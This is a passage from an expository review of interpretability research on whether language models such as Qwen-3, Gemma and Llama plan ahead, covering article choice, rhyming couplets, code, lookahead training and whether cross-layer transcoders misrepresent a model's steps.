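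The 4B and 8B models chose "an" only some of the time, but amplifying their planning features helped them too. Hanna and Ameisen call these models' circuits nascent. The models had many planning features active when they got "an" right and far fewer when they got it wrong. They therefore seem to have a working connection from the noun to the article, but don't always activate the noun strongly enough to use it. The two smallest models seldom had any planning features active. The 14B model had many active whether it was right or wrong, so weak activation can't be the main reason for its remaining errors.

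This ability is patchy. On the Spanish task, whose prompts have the same format as the a/an prompts, the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. These features respond to the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so can't by itself determine the choice between "el" and "la". The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 isn't good enough at Spanish. On the is/are task, features for the planned number were common only for small numbers, especially 1. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model lacks features for larger numbers or the transcoders miss them.

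### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32B model write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, then asked each model to supply the second lines. Model-written first lines avoided famous couplets that the models might have memorised. Software then checked the last word of each line against a pronunciation dictionary.

The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% of the time if matching vowels also counted, as in "craze" and "page". Smaller models did worse. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing".

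The researchers traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model and found a similar circuit in the larger ones. For example, given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It began the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features indicating that the line of verse was nearing its end became active. These led the model to attend to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features were active, and to copy features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line. The sound features stayed active until the model wrote "laid", and "end of line" features then led it to stop.

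Interventions support this account of the circuit. Amplifying the "near end of line" features early in the second line made most models produce the rhyme more than two words too soon. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the models had originally rhymed every time, suppressing these features, or the "end of line" features in the first line, reduced the rhyming rate below 20% in all but the smallest model. The lines still read fluently, so the interventions hadn't simply damaged the models' ability to write.

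To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound at the end of the first line and examined the effect on the whole second line. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and inserted features for a different rhyme, taken from another couplet, at seven times their original strength.

In the 14B model, about 40% of the steered lines ended in the new rhyme. This is moderate, but the success rate was only 60% even without steering. The larger models thus plan forward, since a representation at the end of the first line determines the sound of a word many tokens later.

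### Whether the steered line suits the new rhyme

Steering also changed the words in between. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than lines generated by only adding randomness to the choice of tokens. But these changes don't necessarily prepare for the new rhyme.

To find out, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from that line than from the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both.

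The models then finished the lines without steering. Given the steered line, they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the line's words had not committed them to the new sound. Given the original line, they produced the original rhyme almost every time. This difference may come from the test's design rather than from the original line suiting its own rhyme better. The test included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, and a model that always picks the most likely token tends to finish its own line the way it did before.

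Hanna and Ameisen conclude that backward planning in these couplets is weak at best. Under the looser definition from Maar and colleagues, the larger models might count as planning backward, but unsuccessfully.

The test may fail to detect some planning. Many words end in "-ight", and a line can lead naturally to one of them without special preparation, so the steered line may have little room to improve on the original. The rule for finding rhyme features also missed some of them, which would have weakened the steering. Results for the 8B and 14B models did move slightly in the direction that backward planning predicts.

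Size alone may also not explain the contrast with Haiku. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues changed features for particular words, such as "rabbit", at the line break. In Qwen-3, the researchers changed features for sounds, about one token earlier, and a model that represents only the sound of its target word has less to prepare for.

### Setting up a phrase

In a minority of couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models had active features for a specific rhyme word before they wrote it. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such "say X" features can make a model prepare for a word in ordinary prose.

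The researchers took fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from simple children's stories and amplified the features to three, five or seven times their original strength. A continuation counted as a full success if it contained the target word, made sense up to that word, and had changed before the word in a way that suited it. A Claude model judged whether the text made sense, and agreed with the researchers on 80 of 100 examples. The researchers themselves judged whether the earlier text had changed to suit the word.

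In one story, a girl saw a cat and started to follow it, but when the "night" feature was amplified, she "saw a cat in the night" instead. Amplifying a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models wrote the target word more often and were more likely to adapt the words before it, but even the 14B model met all three criteria in only about 10% of cases. When the steering was too strong, models inserted the word where it made no sense or repeated it endlessly.

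Hanna and Ameisen think these features may work by promoting short word sequences that end in the target word. That could be a rudimentary form of backward planning, but with a fixed expression like "American dream" it is also close to writing out a stored phrase.

### Planning and improvisation in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a procedure that can look for planning without specifying in advance which word a model plans or how far ahead. They applied it to Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of its MLPs. A feature counts as a planning feature if it meets two criteria:

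- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's direction promotes a token that the model writes later, ranking it among the top few in the vocabulary.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later one, and stops the later token from appearing.

They suppress a feature by steering against its direction, then let the model continue from there. If a feature promotes the later token but affects the text only immediately before that token, they call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

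Checking every feature at every position would take tens of millions of tests per prompt. Nainani and colleagues therefore first find 20,000 to 30,000 features that are enough to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token. They then keep those that promote a later token and suppress them in groups.

Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the sound of the rhyme combined with the idea of compulsion from "had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

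The result covers one couplet, and the criteria could detect a plan for the word "habit" but might miss a plan for the rhyme. A feature for the sound "-abit" might influence the whole line without ranking any particular word highly enough to count as future-token encoding.

The same model seemed to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second value. It wrote "sorted(marks", then a comma, then an instruction to use item 1 of each pair, since Python counts from 0. A feature that promotes "1" was already active at "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer worked. If the model had been choosing each token without any information about the later "1", suppressing that feature should not have affected the comma.

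Another published example is much less convincing. Given the prompt "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", the model wrote the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. But at each position the model attends only to earlier tokens and the current one, so the activations at "find" can't depend on what the function is supposed to find. The feature there therefore can't be a plan for this formula, although features at later positions could be. The researchers acknowledge that some features met both criteria even though most of the tokens those features promote had nothing to do with the task.

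Of 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, the procedure classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave no clear label to the rest. The researchers found no rule that predicts whether the model plans or improvises, and the model could switch between the two within a single program.

They also gave these 24 tasks to the base model, the version before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six were planning tasks would have been about 1%. The planning tasks may simply be harder. But in one of its failures, on the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues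 conclude that instruction tuning helps the model choose among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

These findings are compatible with the size trend in Qwen-3, even though Gemma 2 2B is smaller than the Qwen-3 models that planned for "an". Precursor influence is easier to satisfy than Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning, because the words in between have to change but don't have to suit the later word. A programming task also gives the model much more information than the first line of a couplet does about what must come later.

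### Why larger models might plan more

Most of the evidence for the size trend comes from five models in one family. Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found that information about a coming rhyme becomes easier to read as models get larger in three families, but that only particular models have positions where they use this information. Any explanation therefore has to allow for planning that depends on the task and the model as well as on size.

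Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn because the model has to represent the later word and also learn what should come before that word in each type of context. The circuit for "an" doesn't help with couplets, which require different connections. Training may therefore exhaust simpler ways to improve predictions before it produces planning, and only a larger model has room for many separate mechanisms. On this view, planning should appear first for common patterns that matter a lot for predicting text, which would explain why Qwen-3 learns to plan for "an" before a line of verse.

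A second possible cause is teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token from the true preceding text rather than its own output. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model still has the context it needs to predict "accountant", and its mistake increases the loss on only one token.

Hanna and Ameisen take this idea from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), which shows how it can go wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order and names a goal at the end of one path. The model must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

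Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to trace the path back from the goal to choose it. Every later step is a lookup, since the training text includes the previous node and only one connection leads onwards from it. Once the models had learned the lookup, which they did quickly, training on the later steps no longer helped them learn to choose the first one.

The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the right path no more often than chance. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a model a random first step, it almost always followed that path to the end, even when the path led away from the goal. Models trained to write the path backward from the goal did much better. So the models were capable of the necessary computation, but they didn't learn it when trained on paths in the usual order.

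Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found that models can still learn some lookahead. They trained each model on paths of a single length and asked only for the first step. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to choose that step correctly when this required looking three steps ahead. Qwen-3 32B, which is 20,000 times larger, reached five steps, as did GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4, but it reached seven steps when given worked examples in the prompt and made to answer without writing out any reasoning.

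Size helped more with the number of paths than with the number of steps. The tiny transformer couldn't handle ten paths even at three steps, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved that task perfectly. But Qwen failed at four steps however few paths there were. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard problems. The main obstacle at greater depths therefore seems to be discovering a method during training, more than having the capacity to carry it out.

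Depth here means the number of dependent lookups needed to choose one token, not how many words ahead the model plans. A rhyme at the end of a long line might need only a few lookups. The results are therefore compatible with the trend in Qwen-3, but they give a reason to doubt that larger models will automatically learn plans with many dependent steps.

If teacher forcing weakens the incentive to plan, training a model on its own outputs might strengthen it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a response and receives a reward for it, could have this effect, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In ordinary training, a model never has to do this. Their a/an results indicate that a wrong article can make a model much less likely to write the intended noun. The larger models wrote it over 80% of the time after the right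 article, but even the best models did so only 30% to 40% of the time after the wrong one.

They didn't test this suggestion, and other evidence for it is indirect. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues from theory that training on example answers can teach a model which items tend to occur together instead of how to plan, and that reinforcement learning does better mainly because the model explores alternatives. That is a different advantage from having to deal with the consequences of its mistakes, and the analysis concerns paths that the model writes out, not plans in its activations.

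Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models gives no clear support either. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while only the instruction-tuned models became reliable at choosing "is". The researchers attribute this to the training data, because the a/an sentences resemble ordinary text and the is/are problems resemble the mathematics that instruction tuning emphasises.

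## Where a planned rhyme is stored and where it is used

Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that Qwen-3, partway through a line of a couplet, prepares for the line's rhyme. Two other studies from 2026 tested rhyme planning without transcoders, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues called implicit planning a universal mechanism in January, but Ma and Rui reported in May that only one of the 14 models they tested, Gemma 3 27B, uses the rhyme information it stores at the line break.

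### Steering a couplet at one token

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families. They chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. For each rhyme family, they calculated steering vectors from 85 of the lines and tested them on the other 20, with each model writing a second line 50 times for every first line.

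To steer a model from one rhyme to another, the researchers added a difference of mean activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They tried different layers at both positions and kept the layer and position that worked best for each model. Choosing the best result in this way makes a positive result more likely.

Steered models ended the second line in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models ended it in the original one. The clear exceptions were two of the models weakest at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words were single tokens, depending on the model family, and the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only first lines that ended in such a word. This suggests that the vector did not just swap one word ending for another, as it might have if rhyming words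 often shared their final token.

Steering often changed more than the last word. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". All five words after "above" are different.

### Removing the first line and asking for the rhyme again

A changed ending shows only that the rhyme depends on the steered token. Maar and colleagues use a regeneration test to find out whether the earlier words also lead up to the rhyme. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete "trick" and the whole first line, so nothing indicates that the text should rhyme, and the model continues from "And stood for years, enduring every". The trial counts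 as a success if the model writes "trick" or any other word in the "-ick" family.

Few readers would expect "trick" after those words, so the test is informative only when averaged over many lines. If the model ignored the rhyme until the last word, lines written to rhyme with "brick" should produce "-ick" endings no more often than endings from another family. The researchers use the average rate for the other families as their chance level. If, to use invented numbers, 8% of these completions ended in "-ick" and an average of 2% in each other family, the words in the middle must have favoured "-ick".

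When steered towards "-ain", the model followed the same first line with "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". After "enduring sun and", "rain" is an obvious choice, and the line leads to its rhyme much more naturally than the original does.

Every model scored above chance on unsteered lines. Steered lines led back to the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led back to the original one. The vector therefore changed the middle of the line in a way that made the new rhyme more likely, which Maar and colleagues call successful backward planning.

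The first line's topic could explain part of this. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or light, so the model may choose "bright" in the second line because it fits the subject, even if it ignores the rhyme. Steering partially controls for this because the text of the first line stays the same. But the vector is an average over lines that end in such words, so it may carry their topic as well as their sound. "Golden" may have appeared because the vector made the model more likely to write about light, rather than because the line had to end in "light".

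The test also doesn't show how early the preparation begins. The last few words alone may prepare for the rhyme, as "sun and" does for "rain". To measure timing, the researchers compared the model's predictions with and without steering at every token of the second line. Steering changed the predictions at more of these tokens in larger and instruction-tuned models, but the point where it first changed them varied much less with size. Larger models therefore seem to use the rhyme at more points in the line without starting much earlier.

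### Articles and verbs in answers to questions

Maar and colleagues also steered models that were answering questions. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one noun or the other. Steering near the end of a question made the other noun more common in the answer. In all 23 models, it also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" toward the article that fits that noun, even though the article comes before the noun.

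Steering had less effect when the question strongly suggested one answer. It worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as which large mammal is endangered. The researchers suspect that when a question is less neutral, the model spreads information about the answer over several tokens.

The nouns in every pair differ in article as well as meaning, which weakens the article result. The vector may promote "an" directly, without the model choosing it because of "elephant". Subtracting what all the vectors towards "an" nouns have in common would test this. If the article still changed, the noun would be the more likely cause.

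A smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B used questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", which the model should continue with "are 3". When the researchers steered at the question mark towards an answer of 1, the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" in the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore can't explain the changed number, which suggests that the steering vector encoded the number itself.

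The keys question was unusual, however. Across all test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" in only 9% of cases. Steering from 1 to 3 produced "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number. A vector that acts directly on the verb would produce that result, so this experiment gives only patchy support for planning.

### How the rhyme reaches the middle of the line

Maar and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They steered the model at the newline and looked for tokens around the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the predictions. At these tokens, two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, carry much of the steering effect from the end of the first line.

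To measure their contribution, the researchers ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had with steering. They compared the logits of the first token in the steered completion and the first token in the original one:

share recovered = (patched − unsteered) ÷ (steered − unsteered)

In the couplet about the house, the choice after "enduring" is between "sun" and "every". The logit difference in favour of "sun" was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. Changing the heads therefore recovered 7.21 of the 8.08-unit increase from steering, or 89%. In three other couplets it recovered 59%, 66% and 93%, though in the 66% case the original completion remained slightly ahead.

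So in at least some lines, information about the rhyme affects a word the model chooses before the last one. For example, the choice of "sun" prepares for "rain" two words later. However, the researchers looked at only four couplets, at points where they already knew steering had a large effect. Their results show how the steered information travels, but not how much the two heads affect an ordinary line. The model also doesn't use one circuit for every kind of planning. The heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when it answers questions, where a head in layer 39 seems more important.

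### What probes can read at the line break

Ma and Rui began by asking what models store at the end of a couplet's first line. They tested six sizes of Qwen-3 and four each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model replaced the second lines with its own. Ma and Rui then trained probes to predict the last word of each new line from activations at different tokens.

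The second line's last word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency. In couplets, probes at the newline did much better than that, and much better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme.

In Gemma 3, the largest gap in accuracy between the newline and the first token of the second line rose from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. The largest Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models also had a clear gap, but in models from those families with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not clearly different from zero.

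The rhyme sound alone makes the last word easier to guess, so the probes' success doesn't show that the models had chosen that word. As Ma and Rui point out, the newline may have picked up information from the first rhyme word through attention, without any later step using it.

### The shift from the last word to the newline

Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the model uses the planned rhyme. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The two words have similar meanings but different rhymes. After one successful patch from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, the model ended its line with "someone would appear".

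In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, replacing the last word's activation worked well in early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30. At the same point, replacing the newline's activation began to work, and its success rate peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). By then the model seems to have copied the rhyme information to the newline, so a change at the last word comes too late. In every other model, replacing the newline's activation had little or no effect in any layer.

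The researchers also replaced the activations at one token in every layer at once. The table gives the share of second lines that used the new rhyme.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Next, Ma and Rui looked in Gemma 3 27B for the heads that copy the rhyme to the newline. Changing one head at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly the newline attends to the last word. Changing the top three together had almost no effect, while changing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

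In a stricter test, the researchers used path patching to change only what these heads receive from the last word. Doing this for the same five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines. That is 90% of the 63% they got by replacing everything at the newline in the best layer. Adding more heads didn't help, and with 15 heads the rate fell to 32%.

These five heads copy the rhyme from the first line's last word to the newline, before the second line begins, while the two in Gemma 2 9B carry it from the end of the first line into the second.

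### Controls and sample size

A patch could change a rhyme just by disrupting the model. Ma and Rui checked for this in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen-3 32B by replacing the last word's activation with zeros or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These changes rarely or never produced the new rhyme. They did not run these controls at the newline, but changing random heads or the MLPs there never produced the new rhyme.

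The main weakness of the patching results is that they all come from five pairs of prompts. In the best layer, success ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The 20 completions drawn from each pair are not independent tests, so the researchers rightly used the pair as the unit when calculating confidence intervals. The 90% figure for the five heads is especially uncertain because its interval extends beyond 100%.

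Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with many more prompts, using steering vectors for ten rhyme families, each based on 100 lines. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it again had almost no effect. The difference between the models is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the five pairs.

The experiment can't distinguish planning from improvisation, because Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end, and their printed prompts already include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that".

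### Why one study finds planning everywhere

The two studies mostly agree on the models they both tested. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so Gemma 3 27B is the only model where they could have found the same effect. Ma and Rui also got the same pattern with steering as with patching, so the method doesn't explain the different conclusions.

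The conclusions differ because the researchers asked different questions. Maar and colleagues asked whether information at the end of the first line, on either the last word or the newline, affects the rhyme and the words before it. Ma and Rui asked whether a model moves that information to the newline and uses it from there. They define an active planning site as any position where a patch redirects the rhyme. By that definition, the last word is a planning site in most of their models, although they describe those models as only conditioning on it.

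"Universal" is a strong word for results from four model families and two kinds of task, especially since the effects were weaker in the smallest models. "Only Gemma 3 27B" is also easy to misread, because it refers to where a model stores the rhyme, not whether it plans.

Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't, so size alone can't explain the difference between models. Tokenization is a possible cause, because Qwen-3 and Llama merge a comma and the following newline into one token while Gemma keeps them separate, although the first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no final comma, and Qwen-3 and Llama still showed little effect at the newline. Jacopin's negative result for the line break came from seven combinations of a small open-weight model and a CLT.

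Individual features show the same contrast. Maar and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that activates on words rhyming with "night". It also tends to activate on the newline after the first line of an "-ight" couplet, but not after the second, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not especially active on the newline.

A model may use what it stores at the newline even if a patch there fails, because the last word still contains the original rhyme and the model may rely on that more. To test whether Gemma 3 27B can use either source, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, the newline or both. The model still rhymed and planned well when they blocked either one alone, but not when they blocked both. So even this model doesn't need the newline, and the move to it is less complete than Ma and Rui's term "handoff" implies.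 Neither study reports this test for Llama or Qwen-3, where blocking the last word might reveal a weaker route through the newline.

### Whether consulting the first rhyme word is planning

Maar and colleagues argue that changing an early token couldn't predictably change a later rhyme unless the early token held a plan for it. This argument doesn't work well for the last word of the first line, where steering is usually most effective in the lower layers, soon after the model has read the word. If the steering vector makes "brick" look like a word that rhymes with "rain", the model then computes much as if the prompt had ended differently. Any model that can rhyme should change its rhyme in response, even if it improvises instead of planning.

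The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. If changing the model's activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information about the rhyme there. But that information could be a copy of the sound of "brick" that the model uses only when it reaches the last word. Storing the rhyme at the newline doesn't by itself amount to planning, and a model could also plan without storing the rhyme there.

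A model that keeps attending to "brick" is planning only if the word's sound also influences the middle of the line. The regeneration test and the two heads in Gemma 2 9B are relevant to whether it does, but the patching results from Ma and Rui are not.

Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B are the best candidates for planning among these open-weight models. In both, steering at the newline gave planning scores comparable to those from steering at the last word. So a change at the newline, which has no rhyme of its own, also affected the words leading up to the rhyme.

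Even these models seem to plan mostly for a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer them between "light" and "night", which rhyme, after a single first line that ended in "tight". Steering at the newline changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The steering vectors came from only a handful of lines that strongly suggested one of the two words. The result is some evidence that the larger model represents a particular word in advance, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to with "rabbit". But the researchers don't report whether the words before "light" or "night" changed to fit.

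### Why Qwen-3 looks different in two tests

The remaining conflict is over Qwen-3. Maar and colleagues found evidence of backward planning in every version they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines led to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Both teams removed the last word of the line and had the model finish it again, but their tests differ in several ways.

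| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they changed | The average difference between rhyme families | Features that fit a rule for rhyme sounds |
| First line present when the model finishes the line | No | Yes |
| Steering still on at that point | No | On in one version, off in another |
| What they compared | The target rhyme family with the other families | Steered lines with original lines |
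| Result for Qwen-3 | Above chance | No clear advantage for steered lines |

The first line may matter most. Without it, the model has only the middle of the second line to suggest a rhyme, so even a slight preference can be detectable. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still has a strong rhyme signal. If the steering works on a couplet, the model may find a suitable rhyme from almost any line, and if it doesn't, even a well-prepared line may not be enough. The steered and original lines would then lead to suitable rhymes about equally often, even if the steered ones contained some preparation.

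The interventions also differ in quality. Hanna and Ameisen identified rhyme features with a rule that missed some of them. Maar and colleagues used the average difference between rhyme families, which needs no such rule but may also capture differences in topic. Their stronger result may therefore come partly from better steering and partly from words that fit a new topic and happen to match the rhyme.

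Finally, the regeneration test counts preparation no matter how late it begins. Writing "in the" just before "night" may be enough to raise a model's score. Hanna and Ameisen treated short phrases like this separately from planning a whole line.

Both results fit a model whose wording makes the rhyme slightly more likely, mostly near the end of the line, but which could usually find the rhyme without that help. Running both tests on the same lines from Qwen-3 14B, removing one more word from the end each time, would show whether the wording has this effect and how far back in the line it begins.

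## Whether the traced steps are the model's own

Two reasonable tests gave different results for the same Qwen-3 models. Attribution graphs can also misrepresent a model's steps because a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may merge steps that the original model performs separately. Ameisen and colleagues warned of this, and in 2026 *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated it in a small model whose steps the researchers knew because they had set its weights by hand.

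### A model with a known second step

The toy model has two MLP layers and no attention. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is +1 or −1, and works out whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. In logical notation, this is (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer makes the comparisons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

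If a is +1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. With the signs reversed, f is 1 and e is 0, and if a and b are equal, both are 0. The values g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

So i is 1 only if both pairs differ. The second layer can't compute this without the first, because i is always 0 if e, f, g and h are missing.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the comparisons and the final answer. The other four each responded when a pair was equal, and cancelled unwanted output.

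This CLT has turned one two-step calculation into two one-step calculations, so a graph made with it would connect the inputs to the comparisons and to the answer, but would not connect the comparisons to the answer.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

A lookup table simpler than the one the CLT learned shows why training favours this. Suppose a first-layer feature computes a − b + c − d and has a threshold of 3. The sum is 4 for the input (+1, −1, +1, −1) and at most 2 for every other input, so only that input activates the feature. Its decoder vectors can add e = 1 and g = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 to the second layer's output. Twelve of the 16 inputs produce some output, so a table with one such feature for each of those twelve reproduces the whole model.

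| a and b | c and d | Differences found by the first layer | i | Active features with both steps | Active features in the lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | Different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | Equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | Different | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each row covers four inputs, so the version with both steps has 1.25 active features on average and the lookup table has 0.75. Both are perfectly accurate. Since training rewards accuracy and few active features, it favours the lookup table.

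The penalty also grows with the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors, but this doesn't remove the advantage. In the last row, the lookup feature writes three values of 1, so its length is √3, or about 1.7, while the three separate features each have a length of 1, for a total of 3. Once a feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds little to the penalty. In a CLT that only limits the number of active features, it adds nothing.

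Lookup tables, however, grow quickly. The version with both steps needs 5 features, while the table needs 12. A third pair of inputs would raise these numbers to 7 and 56. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be unworkable in a real language model, in which case a CLT would have to represent more of the steps. But a CLT with millions of features might still have room for the most common combinations.

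Per-layer transcoders trained on the same toy model kept both steps. Their features can write only to their own layer, so the second layer needed its own features, which learned to read the comparisons. Those features could have read a, b, c and d instead, since these values remain in the residual stream. So using one transcoder per layer makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Some readers asked why the missing step matters if the CLT gets every output right. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the model reaches its output. The missing step also affects predictions about interventions. If both pairs differ, removing one of the comparisons just before the second layer reads them lowers i from 1 to 0 in the real model. The CLT's graph predicts no change because it has no connection from the comparisons to i.

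The researchers suggest penalizing a feature separately for what it writes to each layer. In the example, the lookup feature's penalty would then be √2 + 1, or about 2.4, which is still less than 3. One user who tried a similar change while training CLTs for Qwen-3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. The researchers had not tested either idea themselves.

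### Early evidence from real language models

To check for the same problem in GPT-2 small, the researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders in the same way. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They then compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. Nearly all of the contribution to the model's top answer came from features in the first two layers when they used a CLT, but it built up steadily through the layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

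The researchers' theory predicts this, but we'd also expect it from a CLT that works as intended, in which early features stand in for information that the model repeats in later layers. Counting features can't show whether the CLT merged repeated information or skipped a step.

A better test is to break the connection between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should persist if later layers only reinforce the same signal, but fail if they transform an intermediate result into something else.

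The researchers also compared the two kinds of transcoder on one sentence of the MIT licence, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of features at "or" support this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Steering against the second group at a modest strength changed the prediction to "selling". The same steering had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up, so these features aren't specific to the memorised text.

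They found no counterpart to the second group in the CLT graph. The main features in that graph connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify individual words or are active on most text. The CLT graph therefore suggests that the model has simply memorised the sentence, whereas the per-layer transcoder graph suggests that it uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorised preference for "sell".

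The steering result is some evidence for the second explanation, because it came from the original model and didn't need an extreme intervention. But one missing group could also be a gap in that particular CLT. The researchers accept that the CLT may be right in this case and that the per-layer transcoders may have added a step that the model doesn't take.

### Which findings this puts in doubt

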